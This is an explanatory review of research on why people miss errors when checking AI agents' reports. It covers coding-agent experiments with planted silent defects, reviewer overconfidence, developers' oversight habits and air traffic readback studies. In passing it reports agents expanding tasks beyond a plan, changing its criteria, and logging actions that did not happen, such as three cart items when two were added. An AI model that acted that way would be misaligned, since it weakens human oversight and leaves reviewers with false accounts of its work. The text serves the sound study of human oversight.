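# How people miss errors in long AI agent reports, and whether readback, summaries and confirmation steps help

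## What does a person have to check in an AI agent's report?

An AI agent is an AI system that can take actions as well as answer questions. A person gives it a goal in ordinary language, and it works towards that goal over many steps, such as searching the web, running code, editing files and filling in forms. Definitions differ in how much independence they require. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) counts any AI system with tools that let it take actions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) is stricter, requiring that an agent make plans, adapt them as the work goes on and act on its surroundings "with little to no human oversight".

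*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes an agent as a language model that interprets the goal and turns it into a plan, and an action layer that carries out the plan through software tools, memory and outside services. A person who delegates a task to an agent therefore also delegates the judgement of how to do it. Passi and Singh call the space between the request and what the agent does the goal-plan-execution gap. The agent can make errors at each step, such as misunderstanding the goal, losing track of something it found earlier, or failing while using a tool.

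When an agent finishes a task, it gives the person an agent report, which contains its answer or product and an account of what it did. There is usually also a trace, a step-by-step record of the agent's actions and stated reasons. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. They write that traces commonly contain the planned steps, a description of each action and the reason for it, summaries of groups of actions, citations and screenshots. The stated reasons are also generated text, and may not match the process that produced the result. The reviewer is the person who must decide whether to accept the report.

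### Why people review finished work

People can oversee an agent by setting limits before it starts, by watching it work, or by checking afterwards. Watching suits short jobs, since approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, as Anthropic points out. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks the user to approve every action by default, but many users switch this off. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and that the share passed 40% by the 750th session. Experienced users were still paying attention, since they interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users.

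Running several agents at once makes them even harder to watch. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that in mid-August, agents in the company's research organisation ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. By October, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), agents ran for 5.7 workdays per researcher per day, and more than two thirds of researchers averaged daily peaks of at least four agents at once. These are a company's figures about its own staff, who are unusually heavy users. Of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, OpenAI's agents completed 46% in October without anyone stepping in, and the rest failed or needed help.

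Smaller studies of users show the same habit. Eight of the twelve participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study wanted to leave the agent running, do something else and come back to review. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) describes one interviewee who already worked this way and another who watched YouTube while the coding agent ran. Someone who returns to a finished task learns what the agent did mainly from its report and trace.

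### Checking one report, part by part

Suppose an office manager asks an agent to find the cheapest room near the station for a two-day training course for 40 people, and to reserve it. An hour later she receives this (invented) report:

- Answer: The Mill Room is the cheapest of the three venues, at £4,300 for both days.
- Figures: Room hire is £1,150 a day. Catering is £25 a head per day for 40 people. The next cheapest venue, Station Hall, costs £4,900.
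- Sources: The Mill Room's online price list and an emailed quote from Station Hall.
- Actions taken: Reserved the Mill Room for 10 and 11 March. Saved the comparison as venues.xlsx.
- Assumptions: Seating is in rows, without desks. All prices are before tax.
- Not found: A price for the Park Hotel.

The arithmetic is the quickest part to check. Two days of room hire come to £2,300 and catering comes to £2,000, so the total of £4,300 is right. But this doesn't confirm the £25 catering price, which the manager has to check against the price list. If £25 is the half-day rate and a full day costs £38, catering comes to £3,040 and the total to £5,340, which makes Station Hall cheaper and the agent's answer wrong. A wrong price like this is a silent defect, an error that triggers no failed test or warning, so the reviewer has to look for it.

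A reviewer who opens the sources sees only the places where the agent has already looked. One participant in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' second study complained that "we can only validate by the path they go through". If a fourth venue near the station is cheaper than the other three, the manager will not learn that from the two documents on the list.

Checking an action means looking at the thing the agent acted on. The line about the reservation is the agent's own account, and a confirmation from the venue would be better evidence. The manager might also want to know about actions missing from the list, such as a deposit paid or an email sent in her name. To find those, she needs the trace, or her bank statement and outbox.

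An assumption is a choice the agent made where the instruction left room, and that affects the result. To check the choice of rows of chairs, the manager has to ask whether she would have made it herself, because she can't look up the right answer. If the course involves laptops, she would not have. She can judge this because she knows things the agent didn't. Assumptions that the agent didn't list are harder to check, for instance that nobody attending uses a wheelchair.

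In the first line of its report, the agent calls the Mill Room the cheapest of three venues, but in the last line it notes that it found no price for the Park Hotel. It compared only two venues, so it had no basis for the claim. The manager can catch this from the report alone, provided she still remembers the first line when she reaches the last. To get the missing price, she needs to phone the hotel.

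The last thing to check is the answer itself, because it depends on nearly everything else. A full check of this short report might take a quarter of an hour and would repeat much of the work the manager hoped to hand over. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues note that when an agent's account of its work is cumbersome, people either put less effort into verifying it or spend longer verifying it than they would have spent doing the task.

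### Misses, false rejections and misreadings

An oversight error is a wrong decision by the reviewer. It is either a miss, where the reviewer accepts a report or part of one that contains an error, or a false rejection, where the reviewer rejects a report or part of one that is correct. A misreading is a misunderstanding of what the report says, and is not itself an oversight error. For example, the manager has misread a clear line if she comes away believing, wrongly, that £4,300 includes tax. A misreading can lead to a miss or a false rejection, or do no harm.

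Counting only the errors a reviewer misses is a poor way to judge the reviewer. For example, two people might each review the same 100 agent reports, 20 of which contain an error. One, the reader, studies every report, while the other, the guesser, rejects 80 of them unopened.

| | Rejects | Accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 20 reports with an error | Reader 12, guesser 16 | Reader 8, guesser 4 (misses) |
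| 80 correct reports | Reader 8, guesser 64 (false rejections) | Reader 72, guesser 16 |

The guesser misses half as many faulty reports as the reader but cannot tell a good report from a bad one. The guesser rejects 80% of the faulty reports and 80% of the correct ones, so a rejection from the guesser is no evidence that a report is faulty. The reader rejects 60% of the faulty reports and only 10% of the correct ones.

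Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that deals with such judgements, offers a way to measure the difference. H is the share of faulty reports that a reviewer rejects, and F is the share of correct reports that the reviewer rejects. The usual measure of the ability to tell the two kinds of report apart is d′ = z(H) − z(F), where z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of the bell curve, in standard deviations. The reader's d′ is 0.25 − (−1.28), or about 1.5, and the guesser's is zero. A warning that makes reviewers more suspicious can raise both H and F while leaving d′ unchanged, which means that they reject more reports without getting better at telling faulty ones from correct ones.

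Overall accuracy can mislead as well. A third person who accepted all 100 reports without reading them would be right 80 times, only four fewer than the reader. A study is therefore more informative if it gives separate results for faulty and correct work. In a study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, participants who saw a flowchart summary of the agent's steps correctly judged about 92% of correct outputs but only 39% of wrong ones, though each person saw just one correct and two wrong outputs in that format. Participants could also answer that they had insufficient information, which counted as the right answer for some tasks. The table doesn't include that response, though it is often the sensible one in practice.

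### What makes a report long

People who complain that a report is too long may mean several things, including that it has too many words or too many pieces of information. A piece of information is one item that the receiver must get right, such as a price, a date or a file name. The manager's report has about 90 words and roughly sixteen pieces of information. The agent could add three paragraphs about how it searched, which would multiply the word count several times without adding a price or date. Participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study meant this kind of extra wording when they found Magentic-UI's text and screenshots repetitive.

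The number of separate decisions is another quantity, and it depends on how the software presents the report as much as on the text. For the same report, the manager makes one decision if there is a single "approve" button at the bottom, but six if she has to accept or reject each of the six parts. A study that compares long reports with short ones may vary all of these quantities at once, and then it can't show which of them caused the extra misses.

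### Understanding a message and knowing that it is true

Several communication safeguards come from fields where a misheard number can kill someone. In a readback, the receiver repeats the content of a message so the sender can check it against what they meant. For example, a pilot repeats the altitude a controller has just assigned. The sender's check is called the hearback, and a hearback error occurs when the sender does not correct a wrong readback.

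Two other safeguards are the structured summary, for written work, and the confirmation step, for actions. A structured summary has fixed slots, such as requirements met, assumptions made and items not found, so a reader can see when one is empty. At a confirmation step, work stops until a person approves, ticks an item or restates something. Magentic-UI has a confirmation step before any action it cannot undo.

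A readback tests whether a message was understood. That is enough when a pilot reads back an altitude, because the controller knows which altitude he or she meant. It is much less useful to the manager, because the agent's report can itself be wrong. She could repeat "£25 a head per day" correctly, and the agent could confirm that this matches its report, but the price list would still give £25 as the half-day rate. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study, a participant ordering food through the agent read in the log that three items had been added to the shopping cart, and believed it. The cart in the browser held two. The participant had read the log correctly, so the error could be found only by checking the cart.

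Readback has a clearer use at the start of a task, when the agent repeats the instruction and the person can correct it because they know what they meant. This tests whether the agent understood the request, but it doesn't test the eventual result.

A structured summary can repeat false claims from the log. When Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues prepared checklists of requirements for their second study, they ticked each requirement that the log recorded as complete, even if the agent had not completed it. A reviewer could understand such a checklist perfectly and still accept a false claim. Clicking to confirm a report doesn't prove that the person understood it or that it is true, so the value of a confirmation step depends on what the person looks at before clicking.

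### Three layers of evidence

The most relevant studies are those in which people review AI agents' work, but they are few and small. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies with twelve participants each, and recruited the participants in at least the first two from the staff of a large technology firm. Dissanayake and colleagues tested 36 people with a coding agent and found that they often missed silent defects while feeling confident. Both teams used particular agents and short tasks, so their error rates may not apply to a report on two days of work.

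A second, older set of studies looks at how people review other written work, such as programmers checking each other's code. The reviewer's job is much the same, because they judge a finished product that someone else made. But the author is a person, whose habits the reviewer may know and who can explain a choice when asked. Findings about attention and the volume of material probably apply to AI agents' reports better than findings about which errors turn up.

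The third layer is studies of messages between people, mainly in air traffic control and medicine. Air traffic research is the most useful for isolating the effect of the amount of information, because researchers can count the items in an instruction and the mistakes in the readback. But these messages are short and mostly spoken, and the sender usually knows the right answer. Such studies can show how many items a person takes in correctly and how often a readback exposes a slip. They provide little evidence about whether a reviewer who correctly understood a price in a report would notice that it was wrong.

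## How often do reviewers miss errors in an agent's work, and where does the check fail?

Dissanayake and colleagues ran one of the few experiments that directly measure how often people miss errors in an agent's work. The agent's work contained a silent defect in 71 cases, and the 36 participants handed over the faulty code in 43 of them (61%). The researchers also recorded how each person checked the code, which shows where the checking failed. Most of the other direct evidence also comes from programming, where a researcher can plant an error and prove that it is there.

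Each participant used a coding agent to complete six short Python tasks, such as working out what a member owes or merging overlapping class times. They read a list of requirements, asked the agent to write a function, and decided when the result was ready to hand over. The researchers controlled the agent's code so that it was correct in two tasks, had an obvious error that made automatic checks fail in two, and had a silent defect that the checks did not catch in two. Participants could hand over code only after it passed the checks, but the researchers explained in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality. Participants could also read the code, run it on their own examples and ask the agent questions.

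### Where the checks stopped

Participants did some checking beyond the automatic checks in 65 of the 71 cases. In 40 cases they examined a risk that came from the task's requirements, and in 35 of those the check produced evidence that could reveal the defect. They recognised the defect in 30 cases and fixed it in 26. They fixed two more defects by other routes, including reading the code directly, for a total of 28.

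| How far the participant got | Cases |
|---|---|
| Ran only the automatic checks | 6 |
| Checked further, but only in a general way | 23 |
| Tested a relevant risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect, but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect, but didn't fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

Participants who missed errors usually had trouble working out what to test. In 29 of the 43 misses, they tested nothing specific to the task. They reran the example they had been given, or asked the agent to "check" the code without saying what to look for. Only five misses involved someone who had the evidence in front of them and failed to see what it meant.

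The billing task shows how a sensible test can miss an error. The agent had to add up a member's charges, taking account of refunds and cancellations. The faulty version treated a refund like a cancellation, so it ignored the refund instead of subtracting it. Suppose a participant tests the code with an approved charge of £50 and a cancelled charge of £30 (the amounts are invented). The faulty code gives the correct total, £50. The test checks a real requirement, but it doesn't include a refund, so it can't reveal the defect. A test with an approved charge of £50 and a refund of £50 would reveal it, because the total should be zero and the faulty code still gives £50.

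Research agents can produce errors of the same kind. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026) describes an agent that searches an archive for records from a particular year. The search tool's output begins "Found 20 document(s)", but the tool's code caps the list and the output doesn't mention the cap. If the agent reports 20 records, anyone who checks its answer against the tool's output will find that they match, even if the archive holds more. Across 1,200 runs, adding the missing information to such outputs cut the agents' unsupported claims by 62 to 92 percentage points, depending on the type of claim. The new wording also included instructions on how to behave, so the added information may not account for the whole reduction.

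Some participants in the coding experiment asked the agent to check its own work. One copied in the instructions and asked it to handle edge cases, and another asked it to write tests and then ran them. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) tested ten agents on command-line tasks and found that they tried to verify a complete solution more than 99% of the time. When a check reported an error, the error was real in about 93% of cases. But many wrong solutions survived the agents' checks, and the agents repaired only about half of the errors they correctly detected. Agents also check work that turns out to be wrong, so a reviewer learns very little from a line in a report saying that the agent checked its work.

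Dissanayake and colleagues split the six tasks into two rounds and showed participants their results after the first. Participants fixed 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second. They were no more likely to do extra checking in the second round, but they recognised the defect in 54% of cases, up from 31%. One participant said that failing a task "made me think there might be a trap in the questions". The first-round miss rate of 72% may therefore be a better estimate of how often an unsuspecting reviewer misses defects than the overall 61%. The researchers don't report how often participants rejected correct work, so some of the improvement could be due to general suspicion, although the checks do seem to have become better targeted.

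### Confidence and accuracy

Participants' confidence was a poor indicator of whether they had missed something. After 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first round, average confidence was 4.30 when they had fixed the silent defect and 4.12 when they had not. After they saw their results, average confidence on these tasks fell only slightly, from 4.17 to 4.09.

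Participants also rated how thoroughly they had checked the agent's work, and these ratings were more informative. They averaged 4.14 for the defects participants fixed and 3.49 for those they missed. Sixteen people fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and they rated themselves almost a point more thorough on the one they fixed. The ratings were useful only for comparing one person's checks with each other, because people who generally rated themselves highly did not check more than others. A manager might learn more by asking a reviewer "did you check this one as carefully as usual?" than by asking "are you sure?"

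In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in a simpler task. They showed 86 programmers short Python functions, each with an assertion, a line of code stating something that should be true of the function's result. A language model had written the assertions, and about half of those shown were wrong. Participants accepted 74% of the correct assertions but rejected only 49% of the wrong ones. Pooled across participants, H is 0.49 and F is 0.26, which gives a d′ of about 0.6, compared with zero for guessing. Average confidence was about 4 out of 5, whether participants were right or wrong.

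The widest gap was for a function that returns the values two lists have in common, sorted and without repeats. Of the participants who saw the correct assertion, 92% accepted it, but only 10% of those who saw the wrong one rejected it. The wrong assertion looks plausible, and it holds unless a shared value appears twice in the first list. If the lists are 1, 1, 2 and 1, 4, the function correctly returns a single 1, but the assertion compares this with 1, 1 and fails. A reader is unlikely to notice the error unless they try a list with a repeat.

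Kaufman and colleagues then asked ten more developers to think aloud while they judged assertions. The developers found judging easier when they could match an assertion to the function's description clause by clause. One, for example, noticed at once that an assertion left out the requirement that all the numbers be integers. They usually needed a worked example to find errors of logic. They relied at least partly on intuition in 12 of the 50 judgements, and those 12 included seven of the 11 wrong judgements.

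The main experiment also tested comments in ordinary English, which didn't improve accuracy overall, even when they described the assertion exactly. Participants did worse with comments that left out a condition than with exact ones. They were right 54% of the time with the incomplete comments and 63% of the time with no comment, though the researchers call the evidence for that difference anecdotal. Incomplete comments also raised average confidence from 3.99 to 4.25. An incomplete agent report could plausibly have the same effect, since it is also an explanation in ordinary language. But these comments were only a sentence or so long, and the assertions came from a study that used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now old models.

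Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also saw confidence rise without a meaningful gain in accuracy when they tested a new interface for checking a web agent. Two studies of general problem-solving also found overconfidence, though they add only a little to the case about agents. In *On the Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Human Problem-Solving* (2025), a small pilot study, people's belief in AI-assisted answers exceeded the answers' correctness by 9.5 percentage points on the simplest problem and 21.5 points on a harder one. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) reports that people overestimated their ability to spot incorrect solutions in all three waves of a study.

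### Time, skill and recent failures

Participants in the coding experiment spent an average of 10.8 minutes on a task when they caught the silent defect and 5.8 minutes when they missed it. Part of that gap is probably time spent fixing the defect. The gap was smaller in Kaufman and colleagues' study, where participants had nothing to fix. They took an average of 123 seconds to reject a wrong assertion and 97 seconds to accept one. When an assertion was correct, they took about as long to accept it as to reject it.

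Neither result shows that making people spend longer would help them catch more errors, because a reviewer may slow down when something already looks odd. Participants in the coding experiment who resolved a silent defect seem to have spent the extra time thinking or reading. They spent 62% of the task without typing, compared with 43% for those who missed one. Eye-tracking and heart measurements did not reliably distinguish the two groups.

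In the coding experiment, Python beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. The exact figures are uncertain because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Beginners were about as confident as everyone else, which makes it harder for them to know when to ask for help. People who often used AI agents did no better than people who rarely did. Kaufman and colleagues, by contrast, found no evidence that programming experience, Python expertise or practice with assertions predicted accuracy. The results may differ because expertise helps less in judging one line of code than in designing a test and repairing a function.

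Dissanayake and colleagues also tested whether a visible failure made people more careful on the next task. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. This suggests that renewed attention can fade after a single success, which would matter for anyone who reviews agent reports all day.

But the evidence for this is weak. The group that caught 1 of 11 had only six people. The two groups also had different mixes of tasks, and some defects were much harder to catch than others. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for each task's average catch rate, but each average was based on only about a dozen people. Across the whole experiment, participants caught 39% of the silent defects that came before a visible failure and 40% of those that came after one, so seeing the agent fail did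 not help overall.

### How developers check in practice

People in a laboratory know they are being watched and have no other work to do. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 developers who regularly used agents at work. The study did not measure how many errors the developers missed, but it describes habits that could lead to the failures seen in the experiments. The developers set limits for the agent, planned the work with it and reviewed the result, but rarely watched it run.

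Many of the developers relied on the agent's plan when they reviewed its work, and assumed that the agent had followed the plan if it looked right. Yet *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), another study of developers who supervise coding agents, found that agents could interpret a plan differently, change its criteria, make unintended assumptions or expand the task. An approved plan is therefore poor evidence that the finished work is right.

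Developers also treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct. One said that reviewing test results was easier than going through the code. Several recognised that this depends on the quality of the tests, and in the experiment the tests missed the silent defects. Others skimmed the agent's summary and looked more closely only if something seemed out of place.

The fourth habit was to trust the agent in areas the developer didn't know well. One developer had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, and said, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit." Most agent reports will get a less diligent review than that, but it is hard to say how useful the review was, because the developer admitted to being no judge of Go. Another developer gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed. Agreement is some evidence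 that the agents are right, though both can make the same mistake.

One developer took no shortcuts and read and approved every line, because colleagues on a larger system relied on him or her to know how the code worked. Others let the agent work freely on prototypes, where mistakes mattered little. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as adaptations to having too much to check. A developer quoted in *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026), for example, went from writing a few hundred lines of code a week to producing 10,000 to 20,000 with agents. Corrections add to the work, because an agent that fixes one problem may change something else, and the reviewer has to start again.

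A reviewer who reads all the code can still miss part of what the agent did. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) points out that actions such as running a command or reading a secret (a password, for instance) may never appear in the code change under review.

Twelve of the 17 developers interviewed in July and August 2025 worked for the same company as the researchers, and most of the tasks they delegated were small. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025), based on 13 field observations and a survey of 99 experienced developers, is more reassuring. Its developers planned carefully, supervised actively and didn't use agents for core business logic, but they did not always read the code the agents wrote. Developers who now delegate longer tasks may find it harder to keep that much control.

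### Reviewing AI-written prose

There is less evidence about people checking AI-written prose, and the most useful comes from medicine. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* examined a system that drafts the notes doctors write when a patient leaves an emergency department. An audit of 50 drafts found one that said a splint and a dressing had been applied when neither had. Six doctors each produced a final note for this case from an AI draft. Five removed the invented procedures, and the least experienced doctor left them in. One error and six reviewers are far too few to estimate a miss rate, but the result fits the finding that beginners missed more.

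The audit also found six cases where the draft left something out. Doctors who wrote their notes by hand omitted the same item 21 times out of 36, so many of the omissions may have been unimportant. Important omissions can still be hard to catch. *For the record*, a review of research on voice technology for clinical notes, observes that a reader has to notice what is missing, whereas an invented procedure is there on the page.

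The same review cites a more encouraging result, in which human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. A clinician checking a note of their own consultation knows what was said, so they can recognise a wrong word without looking anything up. Someone reading an agent's research report usually can't do this, because they asked for the report to learn something they didn't know. The figure therefore applies better to checking an agent's summary of a meeting the reviewer attended than to checking its survey of an unfamiliar market.

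### Why there is no single miss rate

Part of the answer lies in the six silent defects that Dissanayake and colleagues planted.

| Task | What the faulty code did | Missed | Average confidence out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class times | Merged classes when one began as another ended | 11 of 12 | 4.08 |
| Attendance | Dropped people who attended more than one class | 9 of 12 | 4.08 |
| Equipment | Kept a machine's first reading in the list, even if a later one existed | 8 of 12 | 4.00 |
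| Waiting list | Kept a person's first request in the list, even if another was earlier | 6 of 11 | 4.27 |
| Class tags | Treated "HIIT" and "hiit" as different tags | 6 of 12 | 3.83 |
| Billing | Ignored refunds | 3 of 12 | 4.50 |

The miss rate was 25% for the billing defect and 92% for the defect in class times, so the overall average of 61% depends on which six errors the researchers chose. Nobody knows how closely those errors resemble the ones agents make in ordinary work. Pilot tests had not revealed the difference in difficulty, so even the people who designed the defects could not tell in advance which ones reviewers would catch.

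The miss rate also depends on what a study counts as a miss. Kaufman and colleagues' participants only had to say whether a claim was right, while those in the coding experiment also had to fix the error. If the four people who recognised an error but failed to fix it had counted as successes, the miss rate in that experiment would fall from 61% to 55%. Earlier studies of AI advice differ even more in what they measure. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) compares studies that measured how often people accepted a wrong prediction in a maze, how often they disagreed with bad suggestions about nutrition, and how good consultants' work was when they used AI on tasks beyond its abilities. Averaging these results would not give a meaningful number.

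The share of accepted work that is wrong depends on how often the agent makes mistakes as well as how often reviewers miss them, so even a reliable miss rate is not enough to estimate it. Suppose reviewers miss 61% of faulty reports and never reject a correct one. If 5 in every 100 reports are faulty, about 3% of the accepted reports will contain an error. At the same miss rate, the share rises to about 21% if 30 in every 100 reports are faulty.

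## Do errors rise with the amount of information in a spoken message?

The coding experiments used short tasks of similar size, so they can't show whether people make more errors when they have more to take in. Radio messages between air traffic controllers and pilots offer a better test. Pilots usually make more errors when a controller puts more information into one message, but the increase is steep in some settings and barely noticeable in others. Its size also depends heavily on how researchers count the information and the errors. All of this evidence comes from people talking to people, and it concerns whether the pilot took in the message, not whether the message was right.

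### Why air traffic control has the best counts

Air traffic facilities record their radio traffic, so researchers can study thousands of real messages. Controllers use set phrases that contain a few values, such as an altitude, a heading (the compass direction to fly) or a radio frequency, and researchers can count how many of these a pilot has to take in. The pilot then reads the message back, so researchers can compare the two versions word for word. People who read an agent report rarely leave such a clear record of what they took from it.

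Counting wrong readbacks misses some errors. A pilot who answers only "roger" may have misheard the message without anyone knowing. Pilots who realise that they missed something can ask the controller to repeat it, so some studies count both wrong readbacks and requests for a repeat as miscommunications.

### Long messages between airports and near them

*An Analysis of En Route Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (Cardosi, 1993) examined 48 hours of tape from eight US centres that guide aircraft between airports. The study counted a word or set of words as one piece of information if it was new to the pilot and necessary for understanding the message. By this count, 78% of the messages contained only one or two pieces.

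A later report for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) summarises the error rates. Between 1% and 3% of messages with one to four pieces of information led to a miscommunication, compared with 8% of messages with five or more. Pilots read back fewer than 1% of all messages wrongly. The longer messages made up 4% of all messages but 26% of the wrong readbacks, so a longer message was about eight times as likely as a shorter one to be read back wrongly (26 ÷ 4 is about eight times 74 ÷ 96).

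Longer messages are bound to produce more errors, because a pilot who hears five pieces of information has five chances to get something wrong. Most of the shorter messages had one or two pieces, so the extra chances alone might make a long message about three times as risky. An eightfold difference suggests that either each piece became harder to get right or controllers sent long messages at difficult moments.

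Miscommunication rose much less steeply with message length in airport control towers, which were studied with the same method. Analysts reviewed 48 hours of tape from ten towers, containing 8,444 substantive messages, 46% of which had four or more pieces of information. The miscommunication rate stayed below 1% for messages with one to five pieces, then reached 1.4% at six and 1.3% at seven.

Pilots near an airport often know what instructions to expect because they follow standard arrival and departure routes, listen to recorded information about the airport, and hear the controller talking to other aircraft. A pilot who knows the airport may take in a string of taxiway names as one familiar route. But expectations can also mislead pilots. One controller told a pilot to change to runway 16 left, and the pilot read back 16 right, apparently because he or she had expected that runway.

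The tower tapes contained only 19 wrong readbacks, too few to establish how the error rate changes with the amount of information in a message. None of the 19 involved a message with nine or more pieces of information, but pilots read back only about 135 messages of that length. If 2% of such readbacks were normally wrong, a set of 135 would still contain no errors about one time in fifteen.

Tower pilots read back only 8% of the messages that contained one piece of information and merely acknowledged most of the rest, so nearly all of their mistakes with these messages would have gone unrecorded. This makes short messages look safer than they were and could exaggerate any rise in errors with length.

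### Two ways to count the same message

Two later FAA studies of air traffic control (ATC) messages used a more detailed counting scheme. *The Outcome of ATC Message Complexity on Pilot Readback Performance* (Prinzo, Hendrix and Hendrix, 2006) examined 52 hours of recordings from five of the busiest US facilities that handle approaches and departures. *The Outcome of ATC Message Length and Complexity on En Route Pilot* (Prinzo, Hendrix and Hendrix, 2009) examined 51 hours from five centres that guide aircraft between airports. Four of those centres had also supplied tapes for Cardosi's study.

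The researchers measured the length of a message by its number of topics, such as altitude, heading or speed. They measured its complexity in points, usually one for each digit and one for each fixed word that gives a number its meaning, such as "hundred" or "point". An altitude of "four thousand" scores two points, while "three thousand five hundred" scores four, because it takes longer to say and has more parts to remember.

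The schemes score the instruction "contact Minneapolis Center 118.8" very differently. Prinzo and colleagues score it as six, counting one each for "contact", the name of the centre, "point" and the three digits after the opening 1. They leave out the opening 1 because all these frequencies share it. Cardosi counts the instruction as one piece if the pilot is already talking to Minneapolis and two if the pilot is talking to another centre.

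Cardosi's counting rules also changed between studies. In *An Analysis of TRACON (Terminal Radar Approach Control) Controller-Pilot Voice Communications*, Cardosi, Brett and Han (1996) counted "heading two five zero" as two pieces of information, one for the word and one for the number. They counted five pieces in a message that told a pilot to expect a different runway, cross a point at or above 7,000 feet and then descend to 3,500 feet. Prinzo and colleagues gave the same message 11 points, even though they didn't count the change of runway.

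Cardosi's five-piece messages are therefore not comparable to messages that score five under the later scheme. In the 2009 study, about half of all messages scored six or seven, but 84% covered a single topic. The number of topics is closer to what Cardosi counted in 1993.

Anyone who measures the length of an agent report must also choose whether to count actions or the details within them. "Reserved the Mill Room for 10 and 11 March" is one action, but it contains a room and two dates, and the agent could have got any of them wrong. A claim that people make more errors with more than five pieces of information means little unless the researcher explains what counts as a piece.

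### From one topic to four

The 2006 study has the clearest figures on errors by number of topics, because it includes hundreds of long messages. For comparison, the last column below shows the calculated share of readbacks that would be wrong if each topic had a 3.8% risk of error, regardless of how many topics the message contained.

| Topics in the message | Messages | Wrong readbacks | Share wrong | Share if each topic carried the same risk |
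|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,049 | 232 | 3.8% | 3.8% |
| 2 | 3,252 | 199 | 6.1% | 7.5% |
| 3 | 1,282 | 109 | 8.5% | 11.1% |
| 4 | 576 | 148 | 25.7% | 14.5% |

In messages with up to three topics, errors rose more slowly than the number of topics, and the difference between two topics and three was not statistically reliable. The error rate tripled with a fourth topic. Errors rose in a similar pattern with the points score. The share of wrong readbacks was about 6% or less for messages that scored below 10, between 11% and 19% for scores of 11 to 13, and about a third or more for scores of 16 and above.

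These rates include many harmless slips. Nearly two thirds of the errors were omissions. For example, a controller might tell a pilot to keep a speed of 180 knots until a named point, and the pilot would read back only the speed. When Prinzo and colleagues scored the readbacks more leniently and ignored many of the omissions, the overall error rate fell from 6.2% to 1.3%. They give the lenient rate only for all messages together, so the 25.7% error rate for messages with four topics is better evidence of omissions than of misunderstanding.

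### Dropped words and wrong numbers

Prinzo and colleagues (2009) separated omissions from errors in which the pilot said something different from the controller. Pilots left something out of 67% of the 3,799 readbacks, but in 98% of those cases they dropped only a fixed word such as "point". Another pilot or controller would still know which frequency "one one nine two five" meant. In only 4% of readbacks (151) did the pilot replace a word or number with another, or put numbers in the wrong order.

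As the points score rose, pilots left out more words, but the increase in wrong or reordered items was not statistically significant. Omissions and wrong items both increased with the number of topics. One possible explanation is that pilots shorten wordy instructions but are more likely to get one wrong when they hear several. If so, splitting a message would prevent more real errors than trimming its wording.

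But the two effects are less distinct than this suggests. Across individual readbacks, wrong items correlated weakly with both the points score (0.11) and the number of topics (0.14), and both correlations were statistically significant. The effects differ only in a separate analysis of averages, where the result for topics was significant and the result for the points score was not. That is weak evidence that the points score has no effect on wrong items.

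Long messages were also rare, with only about 65 of the 4,261 (1.5%) having three or more topics. At the average error rate, those would produce two or three wrong readbacks. The study gives two different thresholds for the increase in wrong items, above two topics in its results section and two or more in its discussion.

Prinzo and colleagues recommend that controllers include no more than three topics in a transmission, and that they give a route clearance (permission to fly a particular route) in a separate message. The jump in errors between three and four topics in the 2006 figures supports the three-topic limit. The 2009 data include only about five messages with four topics, too few to test the limit well. The researchers also relied on earlier laboratory work suggesting that people can hold about three such instructions in memory at once.

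### A controlled test with 24 pilots

Recordings show which messages led to errors, but not whether the length of the messages caused them. Bürki-Cohen (1995), in *Say Again*, tested this by varying the amount of information in each message in a simulation. Flight Safety Foundation's *Studies Investigate the Role of Memory In the Interaction Between Pilots* (1998) describes the experiment in detail. Twenty-four airline pilots, each with at least 3,000 hours of flight time, listened to recorded instructions over headsets, read them back, and set the values on a mock control panel, without taking notes. Each message had three, four or five pieces of information. The instructions did not add up to a realistic flight, so pilots could not guess what would come next.

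Bürki-Cohen counted an error if the readback or the panel setting was wrong, or if the pilot left out both. The overall error rate did not exceed 4.2% for any combination of length and number format. Pilots asked for more repeats when messages were longer, which suggests that they often knew they had missed part of the message. Length had a clearer effect on miscommunications, which included these requests, than on errors.

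The effect of message length varied with the type of number. Altitudes caused few problems at any length, and headings became slightly harder to recall as messages grew. For radio frequencies read out digit by digit, errors and miscommunications both fell when messages went from four pieces of information to five, which is hard to explain if every extra piece makes a message harder to handle. Altimeter settings, the air-pressure values pilots enter so their instruments show the right height, had the worst result, with nearly 14% leading to a miscommunication in one format. They appeared only in messages with four or five pieces, so some of the overall increase may come from this harder type of number rather than from length.

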